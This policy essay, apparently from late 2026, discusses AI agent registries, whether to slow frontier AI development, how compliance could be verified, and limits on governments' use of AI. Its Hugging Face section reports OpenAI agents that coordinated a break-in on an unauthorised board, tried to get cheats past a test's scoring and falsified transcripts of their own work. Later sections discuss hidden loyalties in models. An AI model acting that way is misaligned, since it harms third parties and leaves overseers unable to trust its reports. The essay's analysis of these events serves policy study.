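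The system also needs a record of what the agent did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging each agent's actions, its messages to other agents and its intermediate results, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. Finally, the registry needs a way to revoke an identity, and people and companies that deal with agents need a way to find out when it does.

AI agents are hard to register because one agent can split into a thousand sub-agents, some of which last for milliseconds, or merge with another agent. A register has to record which agent created which, or an owner could avoid responsibility by delegating a harmful task to an unregistered copy.

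### Three designs

Chan and colleagues offer a set of tools without saying which matter most. They expect digital platforms to drive adoption, since customers may prefer to deal with agents that someone is answerable for. A platform can also require identification to stop one person from posing as thousands. Adoption through platforms could start quickly, but platforms would have little reason to protect people who aren't their customers.

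*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes using legal benefits to persuade owners to register their AI agents. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier. Standard registration adds defined attributes and legal protections, with limited liability as the incentive. Full registration requires the owner to post a bond and adopt a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes. Werbach expects the resulting information to support an insurance market without a government mandate.

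Owners might use agents to avoid paying for harm. Suppose an owner with $10 million in assets registers an agent with a $50,000 bond, and the agent causes $2 million of damage. The victim may collect only $50,000. Werbach would let courts set aside limited liability, as they sometimes do when people abuse a company's legal form, but the victim would have to go through a long lawsuit. A bond that rises with the agent's spending limit would protect victims better.

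*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) sets out the most ambitious of the three, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). AULA ties each agent to an identified legal person and attaches a machine-readable legal document to the agent. Software checks each act against this document before the agent proceeds, and can also check it against the legislation and court decisions that apply at that moment. An independent registry keeps the records, and revocation ends the agent's authority to act.

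AULA could stop an unauthorised payment, whereas the other two designs mainly help people deal with one afterwards. But a rule like "do not mislead the customer" is much harder to check than "pay no more than $5,000". Software that applied every law to every act would also come close to the perfect enforcement that worries Bullock, Hammond and Krier. Blycha and colleagues say the remaining problems include testing the system in practice and dealing with people outside it. For now, AULA's checks look most useful for simple limits on money and access.

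### A baker's flour order

Payment systems for AI agents already exist, but the American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* argues that agents also need ways to establish identity, make agreements and resolve disputes. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a system for establishing identity, which came out of a workshop in August. A registry would give each agent a pseudonym and keep a profile listing its owner, its permissions and the models it uses. The other party to a deal could ignore the registry, confirm only that the agent is registered, or ask for particular facts about it. A neutral third party would hold the sensitive data in escrow and disclose it only if the agent had caused harm, and then only through due process of law.

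Imagine that Rosa, who owns a bakery, tells her agent to keep it stocked with flour and signs a permission to spend up to $5,000 per order. The bakery needs four tonnes, which would cost $3,000, but the agent orders 40 tonnes from a mill for $30,000. Rosa refuses to pay. With a register like this one, the mill, a regulator and a court would each see different information.

| | The mill | A regulator | A court |
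|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agent registered? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who owns it? | A pseudonym | A pseudonym | Rosa, with an address for legal papers |
| What could it spend? | $5,000 per order, if the mill asks | The limit, if the incident report includes it | The full permission, with Rosa's signature |
| What did it do? | Placed this order | Made an error of a known type, using a named model | The log of this order, including the instructions |

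The mill can sue without knowing Rosa's name, because the court can open the escrow. It may still lose, since an owner's liability under ordinary agency law depends on the agent's real or apparent authority, and the mill could have checked the limit in a second. If the regulator receives 300 similar reports about agents that use the same model, it can ask the model's developer to fix the fault without learning any baker's name.

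### The Hugging Face break-in

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The agents spent much of their effort trying to get cheats past the scoring of a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents were involved and 700 joined the attack, according to LawAI, and some falsified transcripts of their own work.

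Registration would probably not have prevented this. Hugging Face could have refused to deal with unregistered agents, but agents that break in through a security flaw bypass that check. Registration would also have helped little in identifying who was responsible, since OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. Hadfield and colleagues worry more about a future attacker who hides their identity.

A register of frontier models might have missed the model mainly responsible for the incident. Hadfield's version applies when a developer deploys a model in the national market, and OpenAI says this internal model was not intended for public release. The register's off-switch works through buyers, so it can't stop a model that has no buyers. The register should therefore also cover powerful models that developers use only internally.

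Individual identities could have helped investigators work out which of the 1,200 agents did what. But the falsified transcripts show that activity records are reliable only if agents can't write or edit them.

In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in and other alleged cyberattacks. Blycha and colleagues' summary of the complaint lists allegations that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. California already knew whom to sue. It is harder to determine what OpenAI should have done and what it should have told regulators beforehand.

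### Whether OpenAI had to report it

OpenAI reported the break-in to the European AI Office, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether EU law required this. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", defined as those that cause serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The break-in could plausibly count only as harm to property. If "property" means physical objects, as it appears to in this context, OpenAI had no duty to report.

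The European Commission takes a broader view in its guidelines, which count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The code of practice that OpenAI signed has similar wording, but neither document binds a court. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a developer has never put on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, but OpenAI released it only on July 9, when the incident was already under way.

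The broad reading, which LawAI favours, is sensible policy, but a company that wants to avoid reporting an incident can rely on the narrower wording. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

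A report on RubyGems could have given regulators about two months' warning before the Hugging Face break-in. They might not have used it well, but this is the strongest evidence that better rules could have made a difference.

California's SB 53 has similar gaps. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Deception by a model counts only if it shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, which a developer can easily dispute. LawAI recommends listing events that are easier to recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not harm follows. It also recommends letting the state compel records and testimony. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for outsiders to examine whether training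 caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fix would work. METR is the evaluation group where two of the three investigators work. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take months.

### Agents that nobody registers

The people most likely to misuse an agent are the least likely to register it. Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, discuss agents that nobody can trace to an accountable person or company, such as when the owner has died or is a shell company with no money. Open-weight models make the problem worse because anyone can run them on private hardware. The open-source agent OpenClaw had more than two million monthly users by March 2026, according to Ruan's *Governance by Design* (2026).

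Cowen and Pearson would put the duty on everyone the agent needs. Companies that rent out computing power would have to refuse unregistered agents, and anyone who traded with one could become liable for what it did. They cite Rajagopalan's comparison of an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag, which lawful ports may turn away. They admit that private hardware, stolen credentials and uncooperative providers would leave gaps, and that the system would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. An agent could also pay a person to open an account for it.

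Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, replies that every regulation has this weakness. Banks check their customers' identities even though criminals use false ones, because the checks make crime harder. That is a good reason to register agents that trade, borrow or sign contracts. It is a much weaker reason to register agents as a defence against hackers, who may be able to exploit a lawful business's security flaws without dealing with it in any other way. For hackers' agents, Chan and colleagues suggest collecting incident reports from the people and other agents that encounter them.

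### Cost, privacy and political control

A register could burden small firms if it charged for each agent. At $1 per identity, a shop whose software created 2,000 short-lived agents a day would owe $730,000 a year. Charging the owner once would avoid this, and payment companies could check identities automatically for small sellers. The cost of bonds is harder to reduce. Cowen and Pearson warn that capital requirements work like a tax and push activity elsewhere if they are too high, so a government should impose them only on agents that can do expensive damage.

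The threat to privacy is more serious. People may soon use agents to read the news, donate to campaigns and comment on proposed laws, and a register that linked all this to their names would be a powerful tool for surveillance. People could partly protect themselves by using a different pseudonym with each organisation, so that organisations can't combine their records. An agency inviting public comments needs to know that 10,000 comments come from 10,000 people, but it doesn't need their names. Chan and colleagues accept that identification may be wrong for some uses, since it can deter whistleblowers. People can buy things with cash without showing identification, and agents should have a similar exemption for low-risk activity.

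Revocation can undermine these protections. If the mill must ask the registry before every order whether an identity is still valid, the registry learns where Rosa shops. The registry could instead publish a list of revoked identities for anyone to download, or issue identities that expire within hours. Leaks are also a danger. Ruan reports that Moltbook, a social network for agents, exposed 1.5 million of its agents' access tokens. A registry should hold as little data as possible, and a separate body should hold the names.

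Escrow also protects people only if the courts are independent. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames in China to help it collect taxes, and Hadfield and Koh note that it also used them for forced labour and conscription. A government that controlled its judges could find out who was behind every pseudonym. It could also use revocation to cut an opposition party's agents off from banks and suppliers a week before an election.

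The United States set a milder precedent in 2013, when the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which pressed banks to stop serving payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. The department ended it in 2017 after acknowledging that it was hurting legitimate businesses. Broughel argues that the problem was the choice of targets, and that governments may fairly act through intermediaries if they do so openly, under a law aimed at conduct nobody defends.

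That condition is hard to guarantee, because a later government inherits the same power to revoke registrations. The law could require a court order for any revocation that lasts more than a few days, make the registry publish how often officials look up who is behind a pseudonym, and let owners appeal to a judge whom the registry's managers did not choose. A country whose courts cannot enforce such limits would be safer with a voluntary register for large commercial transactions and no register for citizens' personal agents.

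## Government power to slow or stop AI development

Hadfield's off-switch can't stop a developer from using an unreleased model to build the next one. AI companies call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI, which then helps to make still better AI. People still direct the work at the leading labs, but it is speeding up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. (Alignment means making AI pursue the aims its developers intend.)

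In 2023 the calls for a slowdown came mostly from outside the leading labs, but in 2026 they came from the labs' employees and then from a chief executive. A government that agreed with him would need power over training and research, which happen long before a product reaches a customer.

### What the two texts ask for

More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* when it was published on July 28, 2026. Its only request is that the US government support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, and it names no law, agency or deadline. It argues that companies and countries may need more time, but each is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

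Nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter by that evening, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It was vague enough that people who disagree about what should happen next could sign it. One OpenAI signer thinks humanity must slow the AI race in order to survive, while another opposes stopping and promises to fight a permanent pause.

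Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, point out in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the letter assumes that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to slow down is a good remedy. They recommend preparations that would have few downsides if the danger proved overblown. Their recommendation is similar to Winter and Bullock's argument for keeping options open.

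Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and has since asked for much more. In June he called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises:

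1. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access like an employee's.
4. A powerful new model could not help to develop more advanced successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

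Together, these would let the government block a risky training run as well as a release. The power over training matters because OpenAI never intended to sell the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend development, but only when a catastrophe is imminent. Amodei's version would let the government act earlier and on weaker evidence, which would prevent more harm but also lead to more mistakes.

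Amodei would let states pass stricter rules and would hold companies liable for carelessness even if they had complied with the law. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

Even without a law like this, the US government has already used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). But export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, and they contain no standard for deciding whether a model is safe to train.

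### What a 60-day wait would cost

The wait is the most original part of the proposal, and its effect depends on how quickly a company builds models. A wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens a six-month development cycle by 33% to 50%. If AI cuts the cycle to two months, the same wait lengthens it by 100% to 150%. The table also shows Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait and a hypothetical future in which building a model takes two weeks.

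| Cycle without a wait | Added by 14 days | Added by 60 days | Added by 90 days | Models a year, without a wait and with 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 8% | 33% | 50% | 2.0 and 1.4 |
| Two months | 23% | 100% | 150% | 6.1 and 2.4 |
| Two weeks | 100% | 429% | 643% | 26 and 3.5 |

A mandatory wait after each model becomes a stricter limit as AI research speeds up, without a new vote in Congress. However fast the research goes, a company that must wait 90 days can build only about four generations a year, or about six if the wait is 60 days. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

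These percentages are upper bounds, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days. A 60-day wait would delay the next model by 30 days if the new model doubled the speed of research, and by 12 days if it sped research up by a quarter. The delay grows from a small fraction of the wait when AI adds little to research to almost the full wait when AI does nearly all of it.

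Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to a METR study discussed in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). Some researchers question how much of this speedup came from AI, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence and its spending on computing power was growing even faster. Several models contributed, so each one's effect was probably smaller. For now, a 60-day wait would probably delay Anthropic by less than a month.

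If the wait applied only to a "much stronger" model, a developer could also try to avoid it by releasing a series of slightly stronger models, each just below the threshold. Measuring each model's improvement against the last model that went through a full wait would prevent this.

Mandatory waits could also shrink the American lead. Amodei thinks the leading US labs are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). One company waiting alone could lose most of its lead over an American rival. If the law bound every American lab, their ranking would change little, but Chinese labs could keep going. In the worst case, each wait would cut the American lead by two or three months. A six-month lead would disappear after two or three models, and a 12-month lead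 after four to six. If each model took two months to develop and then waited 90 days, a six-month lead would last about ten months.

That calculation assumes that Chinese labs could advance as fast as American labs would without a slowdown, and that they gain nothing from American models. If they advance partly by copying those models, slowing American labs would slow them too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to protect the American lead with tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, and with measures against theft and unauthorised copying of models. Government policy has been less consistent. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200,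 its main chip for that market.

### How an agency would catch a breach

Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, questions whether outsiders can verify this, since nobody else saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The post accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement in its share prospectus would carry legal risk. A law that applied to five or six rivals would need better evidence of a delay than a company's own statement.

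Some of the regulatory tools already exist. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ computing operations, and the FRONTIER Act would use a threshold of 10²⁶. Inspectors could check these reports against the developer's hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 chips for a little over three months. A cluster that size draws roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. However, the number of operations doesn't measure what a model can do, and a more efficient developer might train an equally capable model while staying below the threshold.

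Chip location checks are at an earlier stage. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can sign, and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since a busy network also causes delay. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported advanced chips, and in November lawmakers were trying to attach parts of it to the annual defence bill.

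Workload checks, which would show what a chip is computing, are still at the research stage. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training. The developer would later give a record of the run to inspectors, who would rerun small parts of it to check whether the results matched the snapshots. No government uses such a system on frontier models. Millions of chips already in use were not designed for it, and an owner with physical possession of a chip may be able to tamper with it.

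Even perfect workload checks would do little to enforce the wait, because a chip behaves much the same whether a model is writing code for a bank or for its own successor. An agency would need the lab's internal logs of which employees and programs used the new model and for what. It would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day wait, but training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the projects themselves rather than rely on the company's labels.

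That requires inspectors inside the labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised evaluators lasting, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI made the same promise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies have not fully delivered this access because they also want to protect their intellectual property. A bank can't withhold a file from its supervisor for that reason. A law could give AI inspectors the same right to see files, bind them to secrecy, and make falsifying logs a crime.

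### China and the nuclear comparison

The employees' letter asks for an international effort, and governments have taken some small steps toward one. In September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. If AI agents from a Chinese lab hacked American hospitals by accident, for example, China could use the channel to explain what happened before the United States mistook it for a deliberate attack.

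Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. Nothing announced so far limits the pace of development or lets either country inspect the other.

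China has reasons to be suspicious of a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei does want to deny China advanced chips while asking it to cooperate on safety. If China expects a slowdown to keep it in second place, it has little reason to join.

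People who want an international agreement to slow or stop AI development often cite nuclear inspection as a precedent. Countries declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. This shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks, but the checks can fail. Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency then obtained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Inspectors can also report violations but must rely on other governments to act on them. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

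AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material because a model's weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied by a thief and run elsewhere, and because ordinary businesses use the same kinds of chips as frontier labs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not oblige the United States or China to accept nuclear inspections, because both already had nuclear weapons when it was drafted.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent for two rivals of similar strength. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk until 2001, and their counterparts watched a plant in Utah. Each side could check what left the other's plant without learning how to build everything inside. AI labs are harder to inspect this way, because an inspector who can read a lab's logs may also learn its methods. Data centres are more promising, because inspectors could count chips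 and measure power use without access to the software. The United States and China could therefore probably verify a limit on large training runs sooner than they could verify a 60-day wait.

### Sacks's challenge to the labs

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told the companies in September to "go ahead" and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his argument that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission. He adds that product liability and customers who dislike unpredictable models already give them reasons to be careful. If they still insist on regulation, he says he will treat it as a bid for regulatory capture. He had earlier compared federal testing to a queue at a driving licence office, where American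 models would wait while China moved ahead.

His case has some support. A large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit far more easily than a startup can, as Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues. The article cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new trunk carrier. Sacks also questions the independence of METR, which he says has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic's six-week delay also shows that a company can slow down without permission.

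The delay also shows how little a company may be willing to do alone. The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each would prefer that all slowed down, but each gains by continuing, whether or not the others slow down. Sacks's answer depends on there being only two companies at the frontier, which Google's Gemini 4 makes doubtful, and on those two trusting each other.

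A law also handles the antitrust problem better than a private agreement. In September, a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026) urged the labs to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, with outside verification. But competitors who jointly decide how fast to improve their products look much like a cartel. If Congress set the waiting period, each company could obey the law without coordinating with its rivals.

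Liability alone would not be enough, because a company can't pay for damage larger than it is worth. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* criticizes the September essay for omitting liability, but Amodei's November essay keeps it in full. Limiting the rules to frontier models would spare startups most of the burden, since a company that can train such a model has already raised a great deal of money. The choice of evaluators is a more serious problem. A public body should choose and pay them, to prevent the labs or their investors from doing so.

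Supporters often reply to Sacks that they mean what they say. O'Callahan writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the signers he knows are sincere, and Albergotti reaches the same view of Anthropic's leaders in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). But a sincere company can still profit from a rule, and its lobbying is better evidence than its motives. Charlie Bullock, who agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, says to judge Anthropic by its actions. According to him, the only federal bill it has supported was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent. Bullock says he would gladly change his mind if Anthropic backed a bill as strong as the essay's proposals.

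### A government that decides who may build

A government that can block training can also favour some companies. The investor Marc Andreessen says Biden officials told him that AI would come down to two or three big companies working closely with the government, and that he should not fund startups, according to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026). This is one man's account of private meetings, but an official who could approve or reject each training run could create such an industry. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could block its training.

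Recent events support his worry. In November President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, which it did. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure in the smuggling case that prompted much of the criticism. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's models.

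The wait is safer than the blocking power in this respect, because it applies automatically and gives officials little to decide. But their power to extend it brings the danger back. A law could reduce that danger by making every order expire after, say, 30 days unless a judge renewed it, and by requiring the agency to publish its reasons. The law should also cover models that companies build under government contract, because otherwise the state could hold everyone else back while its own suppliers continued.

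These limits have drawbacks. A judge may lack the expertise to assess a dangerous model, and an agency that has to prove its case quickly might lose even when it is right. But a mistaken block lasting a few weeks is easier to repair than a permanent system of political favours.

### Pauses, bans and kill switches

Many critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI calls the proposed waits "too fast" and says nothing in the plan would stop a dramatic acceleration. Under a 90-day wait, a lab could still build several generations of AI in a year. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so an agency that approves models one at a time would give dangerous development official approval.

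A false sense of safety is a serious problem for the power to block, which depends on a test. It is less of a risk with a waiting period, which doesn't, but waiting is useful only if people learn something in the extra weeks. Amodei thinks they would, because today's models can act and deceive well enough for researchers to study what goes wrong. He estimates that another year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

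An older idea, described in *Coordinated Pausing*, is for developers to pause certain work if tests find dangerous capabilities. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The hard part is setting the threshold, since the experts might disagree about what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Matching human performance is a low bar for superintelligence,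 so the definition could cover the AGI that Bullock, Hammond and Krier discuss. A court would also have to decide which humans and which tasks to compare.

Amodei objects to a ban mainly because of China. Mowshowitz finds this incomplete, and asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If so, the dispute is about verification, and both sides should want chip checks and inspectors. If not, it is about whether developers can make powerful AI safe, and Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts that they can without explaining why he believes it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, makes the same complaint about the employees' letter. He says that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

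The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, is much narrower. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down, including by cutting off users. This would help with a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but not with one whose weights are already on the internet or with agents that had copied themselves elsewhere.

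None of these bills is likely to become law soon. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and he could veto a mandatory slowdown. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act may have a better chance, because it would make companies disclose how they use AI to build new models and leave the decision about limiting that use for later. The disclosures would give the government the figures it needs for the early warning that Korinek and his co-authors proposed.

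## Limits on the government's own use of AI

A law that slowed AI companies would do little to limit what a government does with the models it already has. As Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups*, that matters because every ruler so far, even a dictator, has needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. If AI could do their jobs, a leader could seize power without winning them over.

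On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution lets a majority of the assembly end martial law, so Yoon needed to stop the vote. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command later testified that his commander had told him to drag lawmakers out of the building, and that he himself had told reinforcements to stay on the far side of a bridge. Some soldiers broke windows to get in, but 190 lawmakers reached the chamber and voted unanimously against the decree. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon in April 2025, credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who did their jobs half-heartedly. Robots that follow orders would not hold back as those soldiers and police did.

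### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

One of the three risk factors Davidson and colleagues describe is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, which could come about without a plot. In one of their scenarios, a military buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state is the lawful commander, so his demand for obedience sounds reasonable. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders. A leader wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

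A model could also have a hidden loyalty, serving one person while it appears to serve the institution that uses it. Executives of AI companies are the people most likely to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the development work and few employees are watching. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very hard to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, but they expected it to become easier. They cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams searched a model for an objective that its trainers had deliberately hidden. The teams that could see the training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. A ministry that buys access to a model can usually only question it.

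The remaining factor is exclusive access to very capable AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough chips for 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run the equivalent of between one million and ten billion human workers. Even a million tireless hackers, lawyers and strategists would be a great advantage to someone with sole control of them. Some US officials already get early access to new models under the June 2026 executive order.

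### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments use only agents that are loyal within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The paper calls the alternative an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when the harm to its boss from getting caught would outweigh the benefit of the crime.

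One example is a prisoner who needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to save his sight. He insults a guard, and the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner could sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state would probably pay. But the law allows suits only against a "person", so it wouldn't cover an AI warden. The medical staff wouldn't be liable because they relied on the forged note, and some states are immune from suit, so the blinded prisoner could get nothing. A legislature could close this gap by making the state liable, but money wouldn't restore his sight. An AI warden that refused to forge the note would prevent the injury.

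A statute could bar agencies from buying any AI agent that had not passed tests of whether it obeys the law, and judges could set aside decisions made by agents that had not passed. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that government AI agents deal only with agents whose digital identities certify that they follow the law.

### Whose reading of the law

Lawyers disagree about what the law requires, so someone must decide whose interpretation an AI agent should follow. An agent that relied on its own reading might reach a radical conclusion and act on it thousands of times before anyone noticed. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, as long as it ignores the chance of bribing the judge or getting a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court.

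The president also has a claim to interpret the law. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel does this for the whole executive branch. In 2002 it advised that waterboarding was lawful, and it withdrew its main opinion on interrogation two years later. An AI agent that treated the office's opinions as law would have gone along with the waterboarding, but ignoring those opinions might unlawfully deprive the president of a power, a question O'Keefe and colleagues leave open.

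Giving judges the final say creates a different problem, because a single ruling by one district judge could change the behaviour of every government AI agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues would send such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. A panel would be less likely to make an eccentric ruling, but it might be slow.

Laws also change. If a parliament repeals a surveillance power, an agent that relies on its training may keep using the power for months. An agent that looks up the law in an official database will stop at once, but then anyone who can edit the database can control the agent. The courts or the legislature, rather than a ministry, should therefore run the database and sign each entry.

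Requiring AI to follow the law works less well when the law itself is unjust. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, American marshals had to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Northern juries often refused to convict those who rescued them, while a marshal who always followed the law would have caught more fugitives. A ruler can also change the law first and commit the abuse afterwards, as Hitler did in 1933, when the Enabling Act let his cabinet legislate without parliament. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve, so they don't want perfect obedience to every law. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at Cambridge in August 2025, and perfect enforcement was among the participants' worries (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

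A model could have some freedom to decline an order that is legal but monstrous. This is much safer than letting it take other actions based on its own moral views. But whoever trains the model, at present a private company, would then choose the moral standards it uses to decline orders.

### Records, approvals and caps

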